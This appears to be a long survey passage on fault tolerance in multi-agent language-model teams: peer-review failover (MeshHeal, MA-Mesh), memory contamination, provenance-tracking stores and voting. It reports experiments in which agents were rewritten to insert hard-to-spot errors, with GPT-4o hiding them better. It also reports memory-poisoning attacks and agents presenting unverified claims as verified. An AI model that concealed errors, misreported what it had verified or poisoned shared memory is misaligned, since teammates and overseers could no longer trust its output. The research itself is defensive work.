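MeshHeal uses peer review to detect a failed member and replace its output. A neighbour with the same ability scores each output from 0 to 1 three times, and MeshHeal uses the median. If the median is 0.40 or lower, or the scores differ widely, two reviewers discuss the output and score it again. If their average is 0.40 or lower, they replace the output with a corrected version.

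The scores also build up a record of each agent. The detector works out how far an agent scored below healthy neighbours on the same kind of work and averages its last eight shortfalls. It then compares this average, *x*, with the neighbours' own averages:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / max(*m* − *p*, 0.10)

Here *m* is the median of the neighbours' averages and *p* is their 25th percentile. If an agent's *z* is at least 1.2, two people review everything it produces. If *z* reaches 2 twice in a row, the group stops giving the agent tasks, although it still relays messages. Suppose an agent's average shortfall is 0.25 and its neighbours' median is 0. If the neighbours' 25th percentile is −0.05, *z* is 2.5 and the agent is close to losing its tasks. If the neighbours vary more and the percentile is −0.20, *z* is 1.25 and the agent gets only the two-person review.

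To test this, Chen and colleagues secretly switched two of six agents from gpt-oss-120b to a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The group excluded one of them after 8.0 tasks on average and the other after 12.4, with a range of 2 to 22 tasks over five runs. After the researchers restored the stronger model, the two agents needed 46 and 45 tasks to return to normal work. An excluded agent gets a trial task only about once in ten tasks, and its old scores stay in the average for some time. A healthy agent excluded by mistake would have to return the same way.

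With one pair of strong and weak models, simpler detectors wrongly excluded healthy agents. A fixed score threshold excluded all four, and CUSUM, a standard method that adds up deviations over time, excluded two. MeshHeal's comparison with neighbours excluded no healthy agents and caught both weak ones. But the weak agents in the audit were easy to recognise, with an average review score of 0.08 against 0.89 for healthy ones. An agent that had become only slightly less accurate would be much harder to detect.

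With two agents weakened, MeshHeal answered 83.9% of questions correctly and used 51,000 tokens (units of text a model processes) per task. The best competing system, Symphony, answered 80.7% correctly and used 115,000. The accuracy of a team that sent every task through a fixed manager fell from 78.7% to 42.4%, because the manager was one of the weakened agents.

### Replacing the leader of a robot swarm

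A swarm can have a leader without depending on one particular robot. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* arranges flying and ground robots in a tree with one robot, the *brain*, at the top. Each robot sends what it senses up to its parent, and parents send movement instructions down.

All robots run the same program. Each starts as the brain of a group of one, with its own copy of the formation to build and any goals for the mission. When two groups meet, their brains compare the groups, for example by number of robots, and the brain of the smaller group becomes a child of the other. When a link breaks, the robot below it becomes a brain again and returns to its starting settings.

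If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes its place and continues with the same formation and goals. It doesn't need to recover these from the old brain, because every robot has carried them from the start. This also means that false alarms do little harm, because robots that lose contact for a moment can form separate groups and merge again later. They therefore don't have to determine whether a silent robot has failed.

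The researchers tested this with 65 simulated robots that had to travel together to a marked object. In 50 trials each robot, including the brain, had a one-in-three chance of failing for good. In another 50 the chance was two in three, or about 43 failures on average. In every trial the robots that could still move regrouped and returned to roughly their intended positions. But in some of the trials with the higher failure rate, the group did not finish its mission, for example because failed ground robots had trapped working ones. The main measure, distance from the intended position, does not show whether the group finished its mission.

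The researchers also cut off the whole swarm's communication or vision for 0.5, 1 or 30 seconds. The swarm reassembled and continued every time, leaving behind at most three robots. Its average position error rose by less than 0.7 metres and then fell again. The robots were not allowed to search for lost teammates, and searching might have saved more of them.

In five trials with eight physical robots, the supply of suitable replacements limited recovery. In one trial both flying robots failed, and the ground robots, which cannot see without them, did not continue. Large swarms might also have difficulty rebuilding in time after heavy losses. In separate simulations without failures, swarms of up to 125 robots always formed a tree in time, but swarms of 220 to 250 robots did not in about 20% of trials.

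### MA-Mesh

Members of a language-model team often have different roles, such as architect or tester, so a replacement needs instructions for that role. MA-Mesh attaches a *proxy*, a program that handles failures, to each agent and routes all messages through the proxies. Before work starts, a language model divides the task, assigns the roles and decides which proxies will review whose work. For example, the server-side developer's proxy checks that the architect's design includes the data formats the developer will need.

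For each request, a proxy follows these steps:

1. It calls its agent and waits for an answer until the timeout.
2. If no answer comes, it has the agent replaced and returns to step 1.
3. If an answer comes, the reviewing proxies check it. An agent without assigned reviewers gets a review from its own proxy.
4. If the reviewers accept the answer, the proxy passes it on.
5. If they reject it, the agent revises it using their feedback, up to a set number of times.
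6. If the answer is still not good enough, the proxy has the agent replaced and returns to step 1.

When the allowed replacements run out, the proxy passes on the last answer even if the reviewers rejected it. A *meta-agent*, which does not work on the task itself, creates each replacement and writes it a better role description. In one case, a corrupted prompt had led the architect to ignore the required file format, so the meta-agent gave the new architect explicit instructions about the format.

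Lee and colleagues injected three kinds of fault. They terminated each agent with a probability of 30%, corrupted the prompts of 20% of agents, or corrupted the outputs of 20% of agents before teammates read them. To corrupt a text, they shuffled its words, deleted 60% of them or replaced 60% with random characters. A combined test applied each fault with a probability of 20%. Faults affected at least one agent in every run.

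All the teams used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. Their task was to build desktop applications with a graphical interface (GUI), and the table shows the average percentage of automated tests their programs passed. The resilience score compares the result when agents were terminated with the result without faults.

| System | No faults | Agents terminated | Resilience score | All three faults |
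|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| MetaGPT | 70.5 | 7.4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C+I | 68.1 | 4.5 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| RTADev | 66.3 | 21.9 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| AgentVerse | 66.5 | 32.9 | 0.49 | 26.4 |
| EvoMAC | 72.8 | 48.0 | 0.66 | 24.4 |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3 | 71.1 | 0.94 | 65.7 |

A team whose output fell in proportion to the number of agents terminated would score about 0.70. MetaGPT scored far lower because its five roles work in sequence, and each needs the previous role's output. The agents that C+I adds to MetaGPT challenge and correct teammates' messages, but they cannot do the work of a missing member. Among the unprotected teams, EvoMAC, which revises its team after testing the code, came closest to 0.70.

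Most of MA-Mesh's protection against termination comes from restarting terminated agents. When Lee and colleagues only restarted each terminated agent, the team passed 68.0% of the GUI tests, against 71.1% with MA-Mesh. Restarting helped much less when the agents' instructions were the problem, as in a test where an attacker's prompt made agents repeat themselves until they timed out. On web applications in that test, the team scored 13.4% with restarting alone and 57.5% with MA-Mesh.

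Lee and colleagues also removed parts of MA-Mesh and tested it again on web applications:

| Version | No faults | Agents terminated | Prompts corrupted | Outputs corrupted | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.7 | 54.0 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 49.8 |
| No peer review | 49.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 | 9.8 | 17.6 |
| No replacement | 52.5 | 3.5 | 14.8 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| No proxies | 46.1 | 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 0 |

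Peer review made almost no difference when agents were terminated, because the timeout had already detected them. It was essential when prompts were corrupted, since those agents still answered on time. Without replacement, the proxies still identified 93% of the agents with corrupted prompts, but detection wasn't enough because feedback could not repair an agent whose role description was scrambled. Oddly, the version without peer review did better with all three faults combined than with corrupted prompts alone. The published figures for these versions don't include a measure of spread, so small differences between them mean little.

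A team with spare members needs failover less. On graduate-level science questions, where several agents often debated the same problem, the version without proxies scored 58.6% with no faults and 50.0% when agents were terminated.

The proxies also replaced or corrected some agents that had no injected fault. Lee and colleagues report how many faulty agents the proxies found and a combined score that also reflects false alarms. A calculation from these averages suggests that about one in nine of the agents flagged in the GUI termination test had no injected fault. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, the figure was about four in ten. Some of these agents may have made mistakes of their own, in which case the alarm was useful.

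In the cost comparison, MA-Mesh's model calls cost $0.170, including $0.055 for the proxies and their reviews, while C+I cost $0.204. Allowing a second replacement raised the score on web applications with all three faults from 49.8% to 50.7%, but also raised the cost from $0.105 to $0.176. Using a stronger model, gpt-5.4, in the proxies while gpt-4.1-mini still did the work helped more. It raised the GUI score with corrupted prompts from 65.3% to 75.3%, and the cost from $0.186 to $1.616.

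Lee and colleagues assume that MA-Mesh's proxies and meta-agent never fail, and leave their protection to the underlying infrastructure. This assumption matters because every message passes through a proxy. A broken proxy could block a healthy agent's messages or approve bad work, and a broken meta-agent could give every replacement the wrong instructions. The robot swarm has no such fixed part, since any robot can become the brain.

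### What dies with a member

When a member stops for good, its private memory is lost unless a copy exists elsewhere. MA-Mesh doesn't try to save this memory. It gives the new agent only the original inputs, because the old agent's state could contain the error that made it fail. This is reasonable for a subtask that an agent can repeat in a few minutes, but replacing an agent that had worked for days would mean repeating days of work.

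| Method | What the replacement receives | What still dies with the member | How corruption can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | The original task and inputs | All its progress | Through the inputs |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of its private memory | Everything since the last save | Through errors already in the memory |
| Handoff notes | What the member chose to write down | Details, doubts and anything not yet written | Through mistaken conclusions |
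| Common store | The group's record of events and decisions | Anything that nobody recorded | Through any false entry, which every reader can see |

A checkpoint preserves the most detail, and the memory can stay private if only the replacement reads it. Checkpoints work best after a sudden crash. After a gray failure, the latest checkpoint may have the same faults as the agent it came from. MeshHeal took 8 to 12 tasks on average to detect a weakened agent, and a checkpoint from that period could contain the agent's mistakes. The group would need to restore a checkpoint from before the decline, which requires knowing when the decline began.

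Handoff notes are shorter, but they can leave out what a replacement needs to know. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed AI Village, where 27 language-model agents pursue goals together for eight hours a day. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, which it condenses when the file grows too long. Its next session begins with that file, so the agent is in much the same position as a replacement. The condensed notes tended to keep conclusions but drop the reasoning behind them and any doubts about them. An entry saying that a problem was solved could survive even if nobody had checked the solution properly.

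The agents also wrote onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and recorded lessons that they later had to learn again. They could search the Village's history, but that did not solve the problem. Kozobarich compares the Village with TerraLingua, a study of simulated agents that could leave written artifacts for others. In that study, information lasted when later agents read, changed and combined the artifacts, but artifacts that nobody reused did little for the group's memory. The Village is not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how much better notes would have helped its agents.

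Notes can also preserve a false alarm. During a game in which some Village agents were secret saboteurs, a technical failure led the other agents to vote out Claude Code. An administrator explained the next day that the failure was real, but the agents let their vote stand. One wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues."

In HearthNet, a librarian agent records tasks, decisions and changes to devices in a shared log, and the other agents load the current record before they act. If an agent fails partway through a job, the root agent uses the log to sort the failed agent's tasks into finished, in progress and blocked. It reassigns a task in progress only to an agent with the necessary abilities. Otherwise it tries again later or asks a person. Some agents have no substitute, such as the one that runs on a phone and uses its camera.

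The prototype, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, saved all 153 events to the log. Its demonstrations included an agent restarting, but not another agent taking over a dead agent's tasks. A takeover could also repeat an action that the dead agent completed just before it failed, without reporting it. This would be harmless for turning off a television but not for ordering a delivery.

The common store also requires more trust in whoever writes to it. Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may crash but do not lie. With a single shared log, one false entry could mislead the replacement and every other agent that loads it. A malicious agent could also use its failure report to insert instructions into the new plan. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by letting a failing agent choose only from a fixed list of reasons.

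## How corrupted information spreads through a group

A false entry in a shared log reaches every agent that reads it, and each of them can pass it on in a new form. If an agent misleads only one teammate, the damage may stop with that teammate.

### One false entry, step by step

Suppose a search robot's heat camera misses a person in room 312, and the robot marks the room as clear on the shared floor plan. A second robot sees that every room on the corridor is marked clear and adds a note that the whole corridor is finished, without mentioning room 312. A third robot takes the mark and the note for two reports that agree, although only the first robot's camera checked room 312, and stays away from the corridor.

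If a camera misses one person in twenty, a second independent reading would make overlooking someone about twenty times less likely. The note is not a new reading, so a robot that counts it as one underestimates the chance of leaving someone behind by a factor of about twenty.

Language-model agents also change the wording of what they pass on. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, examined 360 agent logs and found 43 in which an agent had broken a rule about handling shared information. In 8 of the 43, information that one agent had labelled unverified was later presented as verified. In 29, an agent relied on an assumption without evidence, for example by promising a shipment after the stock lookup had failed. A third of the logs came from a collection of failed tasks, so these counts are a poor guide to how common such errors are in ordinary runs.

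Agents can also lose track of where a claim came from. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares this with findings from psychology that people often remember a claim but misremember its source, and that a claim from a poor source can keep influencing them after they have forgotten the source. The study found similar weaknesses in language-model agents with lasting memory, and signs of group agreement were especially effective at making false content persuasive. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, on questions it had first answered correctly. The model got 56.85% of them wrong after a misleading group discussion was condensed into memory.

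### Four kinds of corruption

| Effect on the information | Example from the floor plan | What a reader can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened | A note still says that someone is on the third floor but has lost the room number | The entry is vague |
| Erased | The mark for a searched room disappears | A gap, if the reader expects an entry |
| Made stale | A staircase is marked as passable, but its ceiling has since fallen | Nothing, unless a newer entry mentions the staircase |
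| Replaced with a plausible falsehood | An occupied room is marked as clear | Nothing |

Weakened or missing information gives a reader a reason to ask. Stale information is harder to notice, especially when no later entry contradicts it. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a saved train recommendation that becomes useless when the team changes its destination, although the change doesn't mention the recommendation. They cite a test in which LightMem, a memory system for agents, failed to adapt in 78.6% of such cases even though it had already retrieved the new information.

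Plausible falsehoods are usually the hardest to notice because the entry looks normal. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a record that Alice graduated in 2015 when the year in the source is 2012. The wrong date is as relevant, novel and recent as the right one, so ranking entries by those qualities cannot separate the two.

### Teams with one member that makes errors

The effect of a falsehood also depends on which agent reads it next. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put one error-making agent at a time into six language-model teams. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 (2022) or GPT-4o (2024), and the other members did not know that a teammate was faulty.

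Huang and colleagues produced the errors in two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's role description so that the agent keeps doing its job but adds hard-to-spot errors. AutoInject intercepts an unmodified agent's messages and replaces some lines or sentences with wrong ones, by default 20% of each message. This lets the experimenter set the exact number and type of errors.

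Each team had one of three structures. In a linear team, each agent hands its work to the next, for example from analyst to coder to tester. In a flat team, the agents talk back and forth as equals. In a hierarchical team, several agents work on the problem and a higher-level agent, such as a judge, decides the result. The hierarchical teams lost an average of 5.5 points on a 100-point scale across programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation, while the flat teams lost 10.5 and the linear teams 23.7.

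The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of error, but the sizes of the drops are less certain. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical teams under the two methods, which do not match the 5.5. Each structure had only two teams, and in three of the four tasks the linear and flat structures had only one each, so a quirk of that team could be mistaken for an effect of its structure.

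Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to the higher-level agent, which sees several answers to the same question and can discard a bad one. If so, the protection comes partly from duplicated work, because a higher-level agent that received only one answer to each question would have little to compare. The faulty agent in these tests was a worker, not the higher-level agent. Errors did more damage when Huang and colleagues put them into the agents that assign the work in two other teams. On programming problems, MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

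Performance fell most on programming, by 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 on mathematics and about 5 on each of the other two tasks. One wrong line can break a program, whereas a translation with one poor phrase still gets most of its score.

Subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones. In most teams, code that ran but did the wrong thing, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0, lowered performance more than code that would not run. When the share of wrong lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three teams did better because their members noticed the errors and asked for corrections. In another case, all six teams accepted faulty code because of a comment that the bug had already been fixed.

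Rewriting an agent's role to make it faulty lowered the score by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5. The drop was larger with the stronger model, GPT-4o, at 18.2 points, because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to hide its errors.

### Challengers and inspectors

Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. The *challenger* adds text to every agent's role description, encouraging the agent to question the messages it receives. The *inspector* is an extra agent that reads every message between the others and corrects errors. The table gives the accuracy of a linear team of three agents on the programming problems.

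| Condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| One agent's role rewritten | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors injected into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The often-quoted recovery of 96.4% comes from the second row, where the errors lowered performance by 32.9 points and the two defences together restored 31.7. The same calculation for injected errors gives 93%. The defences added almost nothing when all members worked properly, so they help by catching errors rather than by raising the team's general ability.

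The MA-Mesh tests showed that the pair cannot make up for missing members. The inspector also reads everything, so an error it introduces or approves reaches the whole team.

### Which faults teams absorb

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of faults on newer models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, in *MAS-FIRE*. They defined 15 types of fault and injected them by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs or misrouting messages. Their robustness score covers only the tasks a team solved without faults, and is the share of those it still solved with a fault. They ran each task once, so some of the lost tasks would probably have failed on a second run even without a fault. This matters most for Camel, a team of two agents that solved only 33 to 38% of its shopping tasks without faults.

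Misrouted messages did little damage to MetaGPT, which writes code in a fixed sequence of roles. When messages were duplicated, looped back to the sender or sent to the wrong agents, it still solved over 93% of the tasks it had solved without these faults. Its software discards duplicates and delivers each message only to the roles that need it, so these faults don't reach the models.

MetaGPT also held up well when Jia and colleagues removed essential details from messages. It still solved over 90% of the tasks it had solved with intact messages, because its agents could look up the missing details in a pool of shared messages. Camel, which has no such pool, still solved about 67%. In these teams, sharing information protected against erased details much as it protects against lost members.

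The pool protected MetaGPT much less against plausible invented facts than against missing details, even though it held the correct task description in both cases. When given invented facts, MetaGPT kept only 45% of its solved tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5, the stronger model, did better because it compared what it received with the original task in the pool.

Checks between steps helped with bad plans. After receiving an unworkable plan, MetaGPT kept 56% of its solved tasks with GPT-5 and 44% with DeepSeek-V3. Table-Critic, a team that answers questions about tables, kept over 89% because one of its agents judges each answer and sends bad ones back for revision.

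The most damaging faults changed the instructions that agents rely on when they check information. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust another agent's output unconditionally, then put errors into that output. With GPT-5, the team still solved only 6% of the tasks it had solved before the fault, compared with 71% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction and approved the errors, whereas DeepSeek-V3 often checked the answers anyway. DeepSeek-V3 was the weaker model on the undamaged task. It did better here because it followed instructions less strictly, which is not a reliable defense in other situations. A similar instruction reduced MetaGPT's score to zero.

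### Runs that look normal and end wrong

These experiments mostly judged teams by their final results. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) examined each step, comparing 614 runs with corrupted information to clean runs of the same tasks. The 32 tasks came from GAIA and involved attached files such as spreadsheets, images and audio. The teams ran on GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen3-235B.

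Mazhar and colleagues corrupted what the agents extracted from the files, for example by swapping two columns of a table or adding the noise of a poor scan. They logged each choice of agent, tool call and memory operation as a short code that leaves out the wording. They measured the difference between two runs as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of codes into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. The result ranges from 0 for the same steps to 1 for entirely different ones. Repeated runs without corruption had a median difference of 0, so most of the larger differences came from the corruption.

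| | Same outcome as the clean run | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same steps | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different steps | 40.3% | 39.9% |

If an operator raised an alarm whenever a run's steps departed from the clean version, about half of the alarms would be for runs whose outcome the corruption had not changed. The operator would also miss more than a quarter of the runs whose outcome had changed. Mazhar and colleagues count a run as recovered when its outcome matches the clean run's, so a team that was wrong both times would also count as recovered.

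In one task, a watermark on an image made the team leave out some of the fractions it had been asked to list. Its steps were nearly identical to those in the run without the watermark, with the planner, image analyst and writer acting in the same order and using the same tools. In another task, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells made the team take nine steps instead of three, with repeated calculations and fact checks, before it reached the same result as with the clean spreadsheet.

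Mazhar and colleagues explain that most safeguards miss silent errors because they monitor whether tools fail, how often an agent retries, how confident it is and how much it spends. A misread number triggers none of these safeguards, since the tool call succeeds, the output has the right format, and the next agent has no reason to question it. Runs with silent errors also used about as many tokens as clean runs, while the detours that ended well used a median of 1.5 times as many. A strict spending limit could therefore stop agents that are successfully repairing an error and let the silent errors pass.

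Checking the content of data when one agent hands it to another would work better. In one of Mazhar and colleagues' illustrations, a misread table header leads an agent to calculate growth that exceeds the company's total revenue. A rule that compared the columns with their headers, or rejected impossible values, would have stopped the table before any agent used it. Such a rule would still miss a wrong figure that was believable and consistent with the rest of the data.

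### Why errors last in a common store

A corrupted message usually affects only the agents that receive it, but a corrupted entry in a shared store can also affect agents that join weeks later, because any good search for the topic will find it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found more research on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or repairing it.

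Stores also grow too long to read in full, so many systems have a language model condense them. Each new version is based on the last, and *KEEPER* (2026) describes how a false claim can survive repeated rewrites alongside the true ones. Condensing may also remove the signs a filter would use to recognise bad content.

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with hostility rather than false facts. Agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, took part in a simulated online discussion. The first agent to reply was hostile in one version and constructive in the other. Later agents had neutral instructions in both versions, and read the message they were answering and a running summary of the discussion. Wang and colleagues ran 200 pairs of these discussions and scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the limit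 for a safe summary.

Every summary scored below the limit. Summaries of hostile discussions averaged 0.085, far below it, yet the messages that followed them averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 after constructive discussions. The summaries had left out the insults but still described a quarrel, and later agents joined in.

Filtering worked well only when it came before summarization. Rewriting the finished summary cut the gap between the two versions from 0.140 to 0.086, while cleaning each message before it went into the summary cut it to 0.0006 or less. A filter with a threshold could detect little once the condensed text looked harmless.

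It is less clear how much of the harm spread through the summary. When later agents could read only the summary, the gap was 0.097 by one of the paper's measures, but the average rise in toxicity across the later messages was 0.012. The two figures should be close, since every summary passed the filter. With Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the gap was 0.015, about a tenth of the gap with GPT-4o mini. The study supports cleaning before condensing more strongly than it supports the size of the effect.

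Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, studied whether a bias can pass from one agent to another through stored examples. An agent answered 20 questions, and for each one a judge that preferred long answers chose the best of four attempts. A second agent with no such judge then retrieved the chosen answers as examples while answering new questions. Liu measured the effect of the bias as the distance between the second agent's scores and those of an agent that had read unbiased examples, so 0 means no effect.

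With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 13.18 when the store kept all the examples intact and 2.03 when a language model condensed them, since condensing also shortens long answers. It was 0 with the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A bias towards phrases that signal authority, such as "studies show", did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The abstract's figure of 11.45 for that bias comes from one earlier run that Liu could not repeat.

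The abstract's claim that no safe level of contamination exists therefore needs qualifying. When 20% of the examples were biased, the lowest share in the study, Liu found a reliable effect only for length and only with one older model. The zeros for newer models may mean that these models resist biased examples, or that they made little use of the store, in which case good examples would not have helped them either.

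Wang's and Liu's results differ because condensing a text removes some features and keeps others. It cuts length and insults but keeps the account of who quarrelled with whom. It also kept phrases that signal authority, whose frequency in Liu's store rose from 3.2 to 5.1 per hundred words. Liu could not show that these phrases influenced later agents, but a reader of such a summary would see more of them and fewer of the details needed to check its claims.

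An attacker can deliberately use the same path. Ding and colleagues warn that false content planted in one ordinary exchange may take effect long after the attacker has gone. An attacker can also choose a falsehood that is likely to pass the checks and that many agents will use, so tests with accidental or randomly planted errors probably overstate how well a control protects against attack.

### Checks before an entry is stored

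Errors are simplest to stop before they enter the store. Zhang and Li's ConsistencyGate compares each proposed fact with the text it came from. A language model rates five times how well the text supports the fact, from 0 for a contradiction to 1 for full support, and the gate admits the fact if the average is at least 0.7. The five ratings take about a third of a second.

Zhang and Li tested the gate with equal numbers of true and false facts, so half the facts in a store without a gate were false. They planted the errors, usually by changing one detail such as a place or a date. The table gives results for the 2024 model Qwen2.5-32B. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates for the two sets of real conversations.

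| Test | False share of the store with the gate | True facts admitted | False facts admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short invented texts | 1.2% | all | about 1% |
| Long real conversations (LoCoMo) | 34.1% | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Conversations about personal details (MSC) | 36.7% | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 |

The gate was nearly perfect on short, clear texts, but on one set of real conversations it let through more than half of the false facts. On the other set it rejected 42% of the true facts, often because the conversation only implied them or spread the evidence over many turns. Llama 3.3 70B, a stronger checker, cut the false share to 19% on the long conversations. The test on real conversations was easier than practice in one respect, because Zhang and Li had already put the true version of each planted fact into the store, where the gate could often find it.

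The gate checks whether a source supports a claim, so it will accept a claim copied accurately from a false source. It can also accept a plausible claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the gate runs on the same model as the agent that writes the facts, both may misread the source in the same way.

Over 100 turns on the invented texts, the false share of the ungated store stayed at 50%, the level Zhang and Li had set. With the gate, it fell below 3% by turn 90. The experiment shows that errors persist and keep damaging answers, but it could not have shown the false share growing, because the supply of new facts was fixed at half false.

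### Records of origin and version

A store can also record where each entry came from and what has replaced it. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe MemClaw, a commercial store built by the company where most of them work. Each entry includes its writer, its source, a timestamp, the entries it derives from and a link to any entry it replaces. In their test, agents wrote 50 chains of four entries, with each entry derived from the one before. The researchers traced every chain back to its start and identified the correct writer at every step.

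Such records would address the false confirmation in room 312. If the note about the corridor linked to the mark on the room, the third robot could see that both came from the same camera reading. Margalit and colleagues tested whether the links survive in the store, but not whether agents use them to discount repeated claims.

The store also marks an older entry as outdated when a newer one contradicts it. This worked in all 90 cases in which the store accepted both entries. But a filter against duplicates rejected 206 of the 400 entries before they reached the check for contradictions, partly because it treats two statements that differ in one word, such as the original region entry and its update, as nearly the same. When the filter rejects a correction, the old value stays in force and nothing in the store shows that anyone tried to change it. Some of the rejections came from the test's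 own repetitive wording, so real use may lose fewer corrections.

Other agents could find a new entry within about a second, but the store took about six seconds to mark the old one as outdated. An agent that searches in between can retrieve both.

Xiong and colleagues propose TRACE, a method that checks records when an agent returns to a team that has carried on without it. TRACE compares what the agent knew when it left with everything that has changed since. It first removes entries that later ones explicitly replace. A language model then looks for changes that may have undermined an entry indirectly, such as a new destination that makes a saved train the wrong one, and a second step verifies each suspected case. The remaining entries must pass four tests, for permission, time, relevance to the task and a traceable source.

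Xiong and colleagues compared TRACE with restoring all the agent's old memory and with starting from an empty one. On a test of errors that spread through group discussion, TRACE kept 92.6 to 98.3% of the valid information available and rejected 98.4 to 99.5% of the invalid information, depending on the model. Restoring everything scored 50% on each measure, and an empty memory rejected all information, valid and invalid. But agents with an empty memory answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly, at least as many as with TRACE in two of the three models. Questions of this kind hardly needed the old memory, so the test shows that TRACE sorts information better but not that it helps agents answer more accurately.

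On a test of indirect staleness, TRACE improved overall accuracy by 18.5 to 27.5 points over the best of the simpler methods, but used about 2.3 times the tokens. It handled outdated information correctly in only about half of cases with Qwen and DeepSeek models, compared with 88% with Gemini 3 Flash. A method that revises the whole store at each new entry was more accurate but cost four times as much as TRACE. TRACE brought no consistent gain when updates stated plainly what they replaced. Its source test checks only that an entry has a traceable origin, so a false statement with a proper record passes.

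### Correcting what agents have already read

Correcting an entry in the shared store does not correct the decisions that agents have already based on it. Yu and colleagues describe a purchasing agent whose approval for an order has been withdrawn. The store correctly shows the withdrawal, but unless the log also records when the agent received it, nobody can tell whether the agent ignored the change or never heard of it. Yu and colleagues built pairs of runs in which one run followed the rules and the other broke them. When they removed one such piece of evidence from the logs, the two runs could no longer be told apart in 328 of 398 pairs.

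Suppose a rescuer later finds the person in room 312 and corrects the mark on the floor plan. The note listing the corridor as clear remains, and the third robot has already acted on it. To undo the damage, the team has to trace the links forward from the false mark to every note and decision that relied on it. Margalit and colleagues traced links only backward, from a conclusion to its source.

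## Checking shared information by agreement among agents

The team in the office block missed the person in room 312 because it relied on one camera reading. It could have sent several robots to look and acted on what most of them reported. This rule, majority voting, is the simplest way to combine such reports.

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three agents are, which has a probability of

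10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

Voting among five agents raises accuracy from 70% for a single agent to 83.7%, and nine agents would reach 90.1%. If two of the five stop, the remaining three are right 78.4% of the time. The whole drop comes with the first loss if the four remaining agents settle ties by tossing a coin, because they are also right 78.4% of the time.

Voting amplifies whichever answer the agents lean towards. If a plausible falsehood lowers each agent's accuracy to 40%, a majority vote of five agents is right only 31.7% of the time.

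### When agents make the same mistakes

Voting doesn't correct errors on questions where all the agents give the same wrong answer because they read the same entry or have the same blind spot. It can still help on questions they answer independently.

| Share of questions with a common answer | Accuracy of five agents | Accuracy after two stop | Resilience score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 78.4% | 0.94 |
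| One half | 76.8% | 74.2% | 0.97 |
| All | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.00 |

The resilience score improves as the team gets worse, because losing agents that add nothing does not lower the team's performance. For this reason, a team of identical agents loses nothing when two of them stop.

Language models from different companies are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes for *k* models:

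effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

With nine models and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models of this kind could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about 9% of those. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared errors may come from items that are hard for everyone. However, Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only 6.8% of the shortfall.

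Studies with larger sets of models found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

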